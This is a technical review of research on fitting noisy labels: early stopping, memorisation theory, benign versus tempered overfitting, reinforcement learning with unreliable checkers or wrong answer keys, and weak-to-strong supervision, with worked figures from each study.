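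Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, most clearly answer how low the training loss should go. They study a linear classifier with at least as many input dimensions as training examples, so it can fit every label. The labels are partly random even given the input, so no rule can predict them all. In their simplest case, training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of the true rule. The classifier's probabilities then approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. If training continues, the classifier fits every label, and its cross-entropy on new data grows without limit.

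For a broad class of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. For these problems, imperfect training accuracy is close to a requirement. But the stopping criterion uses the training loss of the true rule, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it.

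In theory, fitting every label can be better than stopping early. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed kernel methods, which predict from a new input's similarity to each training example. They split the similarity measure into a linear part, which learns the shared rule, and a remainder, which makes it possible to fit individual random labels. The balance between the two determines whether the error on new inputs is lowest partway through training or at the end. At one balance, the classifier that fits every label does better on new inputs than all the others they considered, whenever their training is stopped.

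### Counting what the weights store

A network can only predict a random training label correctly more often than chance if its weights contain information about that label. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, turned this into a limit on training accuracy that holds for any network and any training method. Let r be the expected training error rate and I the information that the weights hold about the labels beyond what the pictures reveal, in bits per example. Then, for more than two classes,

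H(r) + r log₂(c − 1) ≥ H(label given picture) − I,

where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the uncertainty about whether a prediction is a mistake. H(label given picture) is the uncertainty that remains about a noisy label when the true class is known. For ten classes and ε = 0.8, it is 3.26 bits.

If the weights store no information about the noise (I = 0), training accuracy can't exceed 20 percent at this noise rate. The limit rises to 59.5 percent with one bit per example, and fitting every label takes the full 3.26 bits.

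This gives a minimum for how much the 2019 networks memorised, without assuming anything about how they made their predictions. Solving for I gives at least 0.79 bits per example at ε = 0.7, where training accuracy was 58 percent. The minimum is 0.38 bits at ε = 0.8, where training accuracy was 40 percent, and 0.12 bits at ε = 0.9, where it was 24 percent. For 25,000 pictures at ε = 0.8, the minimum totals about 9,600 bits of information about the noise. The calculation still holds with random crops and flips, because the theorem allows predictions to be partly random. The networks may have stored much more, since memorising a third of the labels outright would take about 1.1 bits per example.

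Stored information also limits the generalisation gap. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Xu and Raginsky that, applied to accuracy, gives

expected gap ≤ √(J/(2m)),

where J is everything the weights store about the training set, pictures included, in units of 1.44 bits. Even if the 2019 network at ε = 0.8 had stored only its minimum of 0.38 bits per example, the bound would be 36.5 points. Subtracting this from its training accuracy of 40 percent guarantees a noisy test accuracy of only 3.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. More data wouldn't help if the network went on memorising at the same rate, because J would grow in proportion to m.

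Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore tried to keep information about the noise out of the weights. For each example, a second network predicts how the classifier's last layer should change, without using the example's label. One version of the method uses these predictions to train the classifier. On MNIST with ε = 0.8, training accuracy levelled off at 20 percent, and the network did well on correctly labelled validation pictures. With dropout or weight decay instead, training accuracy soon passed 20 percent and accuracy on the validation pictures suffered, so the best network in this comparison had the lowest training accuracy.

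### A random network that fits every label

The theorems on early stopping depend on how gradient descent moves through the possible weights. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) asked how much a network would still generalise without help from the training method. Their learner picks at random from all the weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit every training label. Nobody could run this on a real network, but it makes the role of the architecture easier to isolate.

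With correct labels, the argument compares the volumes of good and bad networks that fit the training data. A network that is wrong on a share t of inputs fits m random training examples with probability at most (1 − t)^m, which is below e^(−tm). So the volume of bad networks that fit the data shrinks exponentially as m grows. The volume of good networks doesn't shrink. If a small network can express the true rule, one can embed it in a larger network in many ways, by silencing the spare neurons and leaving most of their other weights free. Madhow and Wang call these embeddings deep lifts. With enough examples, they take up far more volume than the bad networks that still fit, so a network picked at random from all those that fit the data almost certainly generalises.

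For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, the error is at most about wdWD/m, ignoring constants and logarithms. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound grows more slowly with width than the number of weights does.

If k of the labels are wrong, the true rule no longer fits the training data. The proof repairs this by adding narrow spikes to the small network, one for each wrong label, so that it outputs the wrong label at that input and almost nowhere else. The extra neurons take up volume, and the bound on the error becomes about

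W(wD + k)d/m.

The theorem holds even when an adversary chooses the wrong labels, so it is stronger than a result about random noise. But when a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound never falls below roughly Wε. At ε = 0.8 this is more than 1 for any network wider than a single neuron, so the theorem provides no guarantee under heavy noise. Even for light noise, the bound of order Wε holds only over a limited range of sample sizes and for networks whose depth grows with the number of examples.

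### The part of the question without a theorem

If generalisation means predicting the true class, these results settle the narrow version of the 2019 question by showing that high training accuracy isn't necessary. The proofs cover short lists of classifiers and simple neural networks stopped early, and they apply to different training accuracies and noise rates.

| Result | Classifier | Training accuracy | Noise covered |
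|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | any from a short list | any level | symmetric, below the threshold |
| Li and colleagues | one hidden layer, stopped early | share of correct labels | up to 25% for two classes, 2.8% for ten |
| *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* | two-layer convolutional, stopped early | share of correct labels | below 50%, two classes |
| Madhow and Wang | deep, picked at random | 100% | far below 1/W |

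None of the rows for neural networks covers a deep network with a training accuracy of 40 percent at ε = 0.8. Such a network has trained past the point that the early-stopping theorems describe but is far from fitting every label. The information bound applies to it, but only establishes how much noise the network must have stored, not how that noise affects its predictions on new pictures.

Nor does any theorem here predict that such a network's predictions on new pictures would follow the transition matrix, as Chen and colleagues found.

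Augmentation makes a proof harder because the bounds above depend on the number of independent examples, and altered versions of one picture, which all share its label, are not independent. A proof would have to account for how memorising the label of one crop affects the prediction for another crop of the same picture, and for a similar picture with a different label.

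## When is fitting every label harmless, harmful or necessary?

A network can classify new pictures well despite low training accuracy, but leaving some labels unfitted might still reduce its accuracy on new pictures. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the best argument that it does. Some kinds of picture appear only once in a training set, such as a bird photographed from an odd angle. A learner that doesn't fit such a picture's label, because it is probably wrong, will do worse on similar pictures later.

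### Why rare examples are worth fitting

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. All members of a subpopulation have the same label, which may be hard to predict from the labels of other subpopulations. The learner doesn't know how common any particular subpopulation is.

Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 correctly labelled training pictures. Half of all pictures come from 500 uncommon subpopulations, each accounting for one picture in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 very rare subpopulations, each accounting for one picture in a million. On average, the training set contains exactly one picture from each of about 184 uncommon subpopulations and about 500 very rare ones.

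Fitting the label of an uncommon picture is useful because one new picture in 1,000 will come from the same subpopulation, while fitting the label of a very rare picture is almost useless. But each of these 684 pictures is the only training example from its subpopulation, so the learner can't distinguish the uncommon pictures from the very rare ones.

If it fits none of them and guesses instead, it will be wrong half the time, which costs

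184 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 9.2 percentage points

of accuracy on new pictures from the uncommon subpopulations. The very rare ones add only 0.025 points. The lowest possible error here is about 34 percent, since most new pictures come from subpopulations that the learner has never seen. Refusing to fit the single examples raises the error to about 43 percent and lowers training accuracy from 100 to about 66 percent.

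Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation. If the labels are correct, then

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted).

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once among the n training examples. With α for the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/1,000, because 184 of the 684 single examples come from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/1,000.

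Not fitting the labels of rare examples adds a lot of error only if subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n make up much of the data. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare cases. Feldman illustrates this with a Zipf distribution, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a learner that guesses on all the subpopulations seen only once loses about 7 points of accuracy, while the lowest possible error is about 15 percent.

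Strictly speaking, even this doesn't make high training accuracy necessary. One could alter a good classifier to give wrong answers for the exact pictures in its training set and leave its other answers unchanged. Its training accuracy would be zero, and its accuracy on new photographs would hardly change. Feldman acknowledges this and assumes that a learner's prediction for a training example tends to carry over to other examples from the same subpopulation. This assumption holds for the nearest-neighbour rule if subpopulations are well separated, and it is plausible for neural networks.

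In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on photographs. They use "memorisation" for correct labels as well as wrong ones. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network predicts its given label after training with that example, minus the same probability after training without it. To estimate the scores, they trained 4,000 networks on random 70 percent subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet.

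About 32 percent of ImageNet's training examples had a score of at least 0.3. They were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

The researchers also looked for training pictures that strongly affected the prediction for a particular test picture. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test pictures, involving 888 test pictures, of which 774 depended on a single training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2 percent of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test pictures, on which accuracy fell from 72 to 45 percent.

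This result matches the theory's prediction but probably overstates the effect. Feldman and Zhang chose the training examples for their influence on this test set, so removing them should reduce accuracy less on other pictures. The strongest effects also came mostly from near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80 percent of the effects were weaker, and most of those came from pairs of similar but separate photographs.

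Sometimes a learner also has to store details of its training inputs that turn out not to matter. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a task in which each subpopulation has a hidden string of d bits. Each example is the string up to a random point, and its label is the next bit. A learner that has seen only one example from a subpopulation can't know which bit it will have to predict later, so it has to store nearly all the bits it has seen.

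For a single example without noise, a learner whose error is within s of the lowest possible must store at least about

(d + 1)/2 × [1 − H(2s)]

bits, where H is the uncertainty function used in the previous section and s is small. With d = 1,000 and s = 0.01, this is about 430 of the 500 bits that an example contains on average, although each question uses only one. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for high-dimensional binary inputs when only one training example is relevant.

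A model needs to store less as the training set grows. If N subpopulations are equally common, a training set of the order of N log N examples will probably have no subpopulation with only one example, and a far smaller model is then enough for some of Brown and colleagues' tasks. Their theorems are also about storing inputs, so they are only indirectly relevant to whether a network must fit its labels.

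### What heavy noise does to the argument

Feldman extends the theorem to noisy labels by multiplying the cost of not fitting an example by a margin. This is the probability that its given label is correct, minus the probability of the next most likely class. Under symmetric noise, if nothing else indicates the class, the margin is

(1 − ε) − ε/(c − 1) = λ.

The argument therefore still holds in principle under heavy noise, but the benefit of fitting single examples is smaller. With ten classes and ε = 0.8, λ is 1/9, so a model that does not fit the single examples in the Zipf case loses about 0.8 points instead of 7.

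The best learner would also leave most of the other labels unfitted, because for a common subpopulation it would predict the most frequent label, which matches only about 20 percent of the examples. If it fits the 17 percent that are single examples and matches at least a fifth of the rest, its training accuracy is at least 34 percent but far below 100. So when a learner has no other evidence about its rare examples, a training accuracy above 1 − ε is sometimes right even under heavy noise.

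Feldman and Zhang did not add noise to their labels, and they attribute memorisation to tuning networks for "long-tailed and mostly noiseless data", so their results are weak evidence about training sets where most labels are wrong. If four in five of the influential CIFAR-100 examples had wrong labels, fitting those examples would usually mislead the network about the test pictures that depend on them.

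Noise also weakens the need to store irrelevant details. If 40 percent of the bits in Brown and colleagues' strings are flipped at random, in both training examples and test questions, a stored bit matches the correct answer to a later question only 52 percent of the time. A learner that stores nothing and guesses is within two percentage points of the best possible error rate, so it would need to store anything only to meet a very strict standard of accuracy.

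Linear regression allows a more precise comparison, because one can calculate how closely the best estimator fits its training data. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) did this in *Memorize to Generalize* for problems with more weights than examples. Each target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The estimator with the lowest prediction error is ridge regression with its penalty on large weights matched to the noise.

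The table applies their formulas to a problem with twice as many weights as examples and a signal variance of 1. Prediction error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free value, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Noise variance | Best estimator's training error, as a share of the noise variance | Best estimator's prediction error | Prediction error after fitting every target |
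|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.96 | 10.5 |

The true rule would have a training error equal to the noise variance, or 100 percent in the second column. When there is little noise, the best estimator fits the targets much more closely than the true rule. With a noise variance of 0.1, raising the penalty until training error equals the noise variance increases the prediction error from 0.57 to 0.61, slightly worse than fitting every target exactly.

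The estimator fits some of the noise because it can't separate noise from signal with so few examples. If it didn't fit that noise, it would also miss part of the signal. As the noise grows, fitting it to capture more of the signal becomes less worthwhile. At a noise variance of 10, the best estimator leaves nearly all the noise unfitted, and fitting every target is about ten times worse than ignoring the data.

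Cheng and colleagues limit their conclusion to low noise and leave the corresponding question for classification open. Regression has no exact counterpart to symmetric label noise, but the comparison suggests that even if close fitting is necessary at low noise, it won't be when 80 percent of a dataset's labels are wrong.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Fitting every label can also be unnecessary but harmless. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their error as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, catastrophic if a classifier becomes no better than uniform guessing, and tempered if the error settles in between.

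The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered because it keeps copying individual wrong labels however much data it has. Fitting a polynomial exactly through noisy points can be catastrophic because the curve swings wildly between them. Some interpolating methods are benign. They follow the general trend nearly everywhere, with a very narrow spike to fit each wrong label.

A narrow spike in the predictions around a wrongly labelled example does less harm in high dimensions. Suppose the wrong label changes the predictions only inside a ball around that example. Halving the ball's radius halves its volume in one dimension but reduces it to about a thousandth in ten. A method can therefore fit a wrong label while affecting very few new inputs, if the label's influence falls off quickly enough with distance.

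Mallinar and colleagues calculated the effect of noise for regression with kernel methods. A kernel is the similarity measure that such a method uses, and its eigenvalues determine how readily it fits patterns of increasing complexity. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i to the power −κ, with κ above 1, and the method fits every target, the excess error approaches

(κ − 1) × noise variance.

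For the Laplace kernel, in which similarity falls exponentially with distance, κ is (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional data. The excess is then 1/d of the noise variance, which is 10 percent in ten dimensions and 1 percent in a hundred. The Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall much faster, overfits catastrophically without regularisation. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but its results closely match experiments.

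Many proofs of benign overfitting assume that the number of input dimensions exceeds the number of examples or grows with it. A photograph's dimension is fixed while the dataset can keep growing, so these proofs may not apply to image classifiers. The number of dimensions relative to examples also helps to reconcile Cheng and colleagues' result with an experiment by Mallinar and colleagues, who trained a network to learn a constant from noisy targets on five-dimensional inputs. The network's test error began to rise once its training error fell below the noise variance. With few dimensions and many examples, it could have learned the constant without fitting any noise.

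Mallinar and colleagues found that image classifiers that fit every label were tempered. They trained WideResNets on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with various shares of flipped labels. With more data, the clean error approached a curve that rose with the noise rate, rather than falling to zero. In their classification experiments generally, these curves were close to lines with a slope of one, which is the sampler behaviour described earlier, with a clean accuracy of about 1 − ε. On a two-class set of photographed house numbers, networks came close to benign behaviour when training was stopped at the best moment.

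"Tempered" sounds mild, but with ten classes it includes a sampler at ε = 0.8, which misclassifies four in five new pictures.

Even the small amount of noise in an ordinary dataset may do some harm. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 160 epochs instead of the usual 90. Its validation loss rose as it fitted the training set more closely. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed no such rise. The ImageNet result is about loss, which can rise without accuracy falling if a network becomes more confident in its mistakes.

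Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's wrong or ambiguous labels and to the network's small size, only about ten weights per picture. They support this with a theorem about a linear classifier for two clouds of points, one per class, where the number of weights is a fixed multiple of the number of examples. If all the labels are correct, the fully trained classifier's error on new examples approaches zero as the dataset grows. If a fixed share of the labels are flipped, that error stays above a positive constant, although it is close to zero at some earlier point in training.

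The theorem proves that fitting the noise does lasting harm and that early stopping can avoid it, but it doesn't show that the harm is large. Its lower bound on the error never exceeds 2.3 percent and shrinks quickly as the number of weights per example grows.

The experiments with added noise show larger effects. When Wen and colleagues flipped 10 to 40 percent of CIFAR-10's labels, the ResNet-18's validation accuracy rose and then fell, and the fall was steeper with more noise. That network has over 200 weights per picture, so having few weights per picture can't be the main reason for the fall.

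### Rules with exceptions

Fitting an unusual label can be useful even if it doesn't improve predictions for new inputs, because some unusual labels are exceptions that a user wants the network to reproduce, such as "went" as the past tense of "go". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study how well a single model can learn a rule and its exceptions together.

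In their model, a share 1 − φ of the training examples have labels that follow a rule splitting the inputs into two classes, and the other share φ are "facts" with random labels. Half of the facts agree with the rule by chance, so the training data look exactly like data with symmetric noise at ε = φ/2.

The difference is that the researchers measure the model's error in recalling the facts as well as its error in applying the rule to new inputs. If φ = 0.4, a model that has learned only the rule has a training accuracy of 80 percent and recalls half of the facts. A model that also knows every fact has a training accuracy of 100 percent. High training accuracy is then necessary by definition, because fitting the labels is part of the task.

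All the nonlinear kernels considered can fit every label without regularisation. For many of them, however, some regularisation improves the rule but harms recall, so a single model can't do its best at both. Certain kernels avoid this conflict, and deep networks considerably reduced it on a version of the task made from CIFAR-10. Similarly, some networks trained on modular arithmetic learned both the sums and the wrong answers.

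However, if the random labels are mistakes, nobody wants to recall them, and only the error on new inputs matters. Farné and colleagues' model is therefore no reason to fit the wrong labels in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

Keeping the training loss high can also improve generalisation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network trained on correct labels only. Each input consists of a class patch and a random patch, as in the two-layer model described in the previous section, and the random patch is much stronger. With ordinary gradient descent, the network identifies training examples by their random patches. Its training loss approaches zero, but its error on new inputs stays at or above 24 percent.

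The alternative is to flip each label with a small probability, drawing new random flips at every training step. The researchers prove that the training loss then doesn't approach zero, but the error on new inputs becomes very small if the inputs have enough dimensions.

The flips stop the network from becoming too sure of any one example. Let f be the network's score in favour of an example's correct label. With the logistic loss, correct labels push f up and flipped labels push it down, and on average these pushes cancel when

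f = ln[(1 − p)/p],

which is 2.2 for p = 0.1. This limits how strongly the network can memorise a random patch. The class patch is shared by all examples, so it keeps growing in influence and eventually determines the predictions.

This result is about training loss, not training accuracy. If every example had a score of 2.2, the average loss on the correct labels would be about 0.1, but training accuracy would be 100 percent. The label flips also change at every step, so there is no fixed wrong label to memorise, whereas the 2019 networks saw the same wrong labels in every epoch. The proof requires p to be small, so Huang and colleagues don't show that heavy noise helps.

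### What separates the three cases

Fitting a label is necessary when the label is the best available evidence about a kind of input that is likely to occur again. Suppose the other training examples suggest class A, but the label is B. Under symmetric noise, the learner should overrule the label if the other examples make A more probable than B by a factor of more than

(1 − ε)(c − 1)/ε.

With ten classes, this factor is 171 at ε = 0.05 and 2.25 at ε = 0.8. A learner should therefore keep the label of an odd-looking picture when few labels are wrong, unless the evidence against it is overwhelming, but overrule it on even weak evidence from similar pictures when most labels are wrong.

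Fitting a wrong label is harmless when it changes few predictions for new inputs. This is more likely when the inputs have many dimensions and each example's influence falls off quickly with distance, or when the method averages over many examples for inputs away from the training points. Training accuracy doesn't show whether fitting the wrong labels was harmless, because it is 100 percent for every method that fits all the labels.

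Fitting a wrong label is harmful when there are enough similar examples for their labels to indicate the true class, but the learner still predicts the wrong label for new inputs. CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of ε = 0.8 is such a case. There, Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier reached 89 percent clean accuracy using features learned from CIFAR-10 pictures without labels. So for most of these pictures, the labels of other pictures are much better evidence of the true class than the picture's own label, which is right only 20 percent of the time.

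## Does this hold for language models and for learning from unreliable feedback?

Language models can also learn the right answer to a mislabelled problem before they memorise the wrong one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch to add pairs of four-digit numbers. The training set had 40,000 sums, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. Each wrong answer was random, except that all four digits differed from those of the correct sum, so the model could match it only by memorising it. Training lasted 12,000 steps, or about 600 passes through the data.

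By step 4,000, the model predicted the correct first digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong digits, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them. This raised training accuracy on the first digit from about 95 to about 100 percent but hardly affected clean accuracy, and the model was still almost always right on new sums.

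In a second task, the model had to combine two facts to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" It again learned correct answers to mislabelled questions first, though never to all of them.

This noise was very mild. The first digit of a sum could take eight values, so the signal strength λ was about 0.94, compared with 0.11 for ten classes at ε = 0.8. Du and colleagues found similar results with 2 and 10 percent of answers wrong, but expect generalisation to collapse eventually as noise increases.

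The model still computed correct answers after it had memorised the wrong ones. Du and colleagues applied its output layer to the second-to-last layer and got the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10 percent. At the last layer, they got the correct digit for roughly 0 percent and the memorised digit for roughly 100 percent. When they supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the rest of the answer correctly almost every time.

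Small changes to existing neurons stored the exceptions. For 3536 + 4028, which the training set gave as 6108, the activation of the most influential neuron fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorisation, while its response to other sums stayed much the same. Restoring the earlier activations removed much of the memorisation and did little harm to performance on new sums. By contrast, Doshi and colleagues' modular-addition network used mostly separate neurons for the rule and the exceptions.

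### A checker that makes random mistakes

Developers also train language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one against an answer key or a set of tests, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. An unreliable checker rejects some correct answers (false negatives) and accepts some wrong ones (false positives).

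Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe such a checker with a single number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0. If J is negative, the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

J plays the same part here as λ does for labels. If a model answers correctly with probability a, its average reward is

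J × a + false positive rate,

which is the straight line between clean and noisy accuracy with J in place of λ. The two numbers are equal if the checker compares each answer with a label freshly drawn under symmetric noise. It then accepts a right answer with probability 1 − ε and a given wrong one with probability ε/(c − 1), and the difference is λ.

J doesn't require a fixed list of classes, which is useful for open-ended questions. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) rejects transition matrices for this kind of training because the possible wrong answers form an open set.

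Average reward is the closest counterpart to training accuracy, and it can be just as misleading. If a checker rejects all wrong answers and 70 percent of right ones, a model that always answers correctly gets an average reward of only 0.3.

Rad and colleagues study a common training method called GRPO. For each question, it takes a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. Right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, so the difference after this step is J/σ. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of the theory, with small steps and large groups,

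dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. At J = 0, neither tends to happen. Noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate".

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python programming problems. For every program the model wrote, they flipped the checker's verdict with fixed probabilities. The figures are averages over five training runs of 1,410 steps each. Accuracy before training was about 12.8 percent.

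| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction clearly changes at J = 0. When the checker was only slightly worse than chance (J = −0.1), the model lost nearly all of its ability.

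The experiment is much weaker evidence about the performance that training eventually reaches, because the runs with noisy checkers were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave the long-run outcome open. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports results consistent with slower learning, across several kinds of noise and model families, but its training was limited too.

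Even if the theory is right, false negatives can severely delay learning. With a perfect checker, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/t. Reducing that probability a hundredfold then means multiplying the training time by 100 rather than by 10.

Rad and colleagues also show that noise can change the endpoint when training penalises moving too far from the original model. The reward and the penalty then balance at an error rate that depends on J. Their experiments did not use this penalty.

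The two runs at J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for the checker with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives, so the formula correctly predicts faster learning with the former. The formula is less accurate at J = 0.7, where J/σ is about 1.5 but the gain was nearly twice that with the false-negative checker, possibly because the researchers used groups of eight answers. A checker that rejects most right answers will often reject all eight, and the model learns nothing from such a group.

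### A wrong answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a different kind of noise, in which the checker worked properly but some of its reference answers were wrong and stayed the same throughout training.

Zhu and Kang began with a dataset from a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, which had reported that training on only wrong answers came within 5 percent of training on correct ones. When Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, they found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker had sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in another form. After a fuller check with language models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4 percent of the data, leaving 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong answers.

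When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, its accuracy on three groups of mathematics tests was 8.5 to 10 percent lower than after training on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Using random integers as the answer key lowered accuracy further, to below that of the untrained model.

Zhu and Kang tried five improved training algorithms with half of the answer keys wrong. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 percent below ordinary GRPO with correct keys, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO on the same noisy data. One of the five corrects the rewards for known error rates, and Zhu and Kang had given it the true rates.

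They also examined real mistakes in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Of 600 training examples, 372 contained errors. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals made five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, 5.7 to 12.1 percent more accurate.

"Destructive" seems too strong for the result at 50 percent noise, since the loss was modest for a training set with half its answers wrong. But more training didn't remove the loss. Zhu and Kang trained for three passes because they saw no further improvement after that.

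The training rewards are especially relevant to the 2019 question because higher rewards went with worse performance on new problems, much as in image classifiers that memorise wrong labels. The wrong answers in the answer keys had come from the same model before training, so it already tended to produce them, and its average reward was 149 percent higher with these keys than with correct ones.

### How far the two results conflict

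Both groups found lower accuracy with noisy rewards at the end of training. They disagree about whether the gap would eventually close, in large part because they mean different things by noise.

Rad and colleagues drew a new random error for every answer. If the model gives the same right answer many times, the errors average out, because the checker accepts a right answer more often than a wrong one whenever J is positive. If the answer key itself is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer every time, and another pass through the data repeats the mistake. Rolnick and colleagues' averaged loss also averaged out the label errors, whereas in an ordinary set of noisy labels each wrong label stays fixed.

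Rad and colleagues' formula applies to one question at a time. If a question has a wrong answer key, the checker rewards one particular wrong answer and never a right one, so J is negative if the model ever gives that wrong answer. The formula predicts that the model will get worse on this question, however good the checker is on average. It doesn't predict how training on a mix of questions with right and wrong keys affects the model's performance on new questions.

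Zhu and Kang's results limit where the theory applies, but don't refute it for independent errors. Errors in program tests tend to repeat, because an incomplete set of tests will accept the same faulty program every time. Rad and colleagues cited incomplete tests as a reason for their study but simulated independent errors.

The experiments also used different models and tasks. A fairer comparison would train the same model on the same questions with the same average J, once with new errors for every answer and once with errors fixed for each question. If only the run with fixed errors levelled off below the result for a perfect checker, both groups' conclusions would hold for the kind of noise they studied.

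### Learning from a weaker model

Labels can also come from a model that makes systematic mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They used the small model as a stand-in for people, to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

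They measured success by

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the large model trained on correct labels. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, which classified 56.6 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. A linear classifier on features from DINO, a stronger network trained without labels, reached 74.9 percent with correct labels and 64.2 percent with AlexNet's. It thus recovered 42 percent of the gap.

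Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since overtaken. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. Students recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed noticeably more than that. On the preference task, accuracy on true labels could start to fall well before the student had seen all the training data once. The student must have been learning mistakes that followed a pattern rather than memorising individual examples, since it had not seen any example twice.

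Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradicted the labels. This raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it trained on.

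How much a student improves on its labels depends heavily on how easily it can predict their mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, with a linear classifier as the student and sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of error. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly improved on them when the mistakes came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features.

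They then made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its opinion to every question. The average share recovered dropped from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. The method that rewards confidence recovered only about 5 percent here, compared with about 80 percent on the original tasks.

### When failing to fit the labels is the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a direct link between a student's improvement and its failure to fit the supervisor's labels. They call this failure the misfit. The theorem is about predicting numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference:

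student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit.

If the supervisor's error is 0.5 and the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's by 0.2, the student's true error is at most 0.3. A student that fitted the supervisor's labels perfectly would have no guaranteed improvement.

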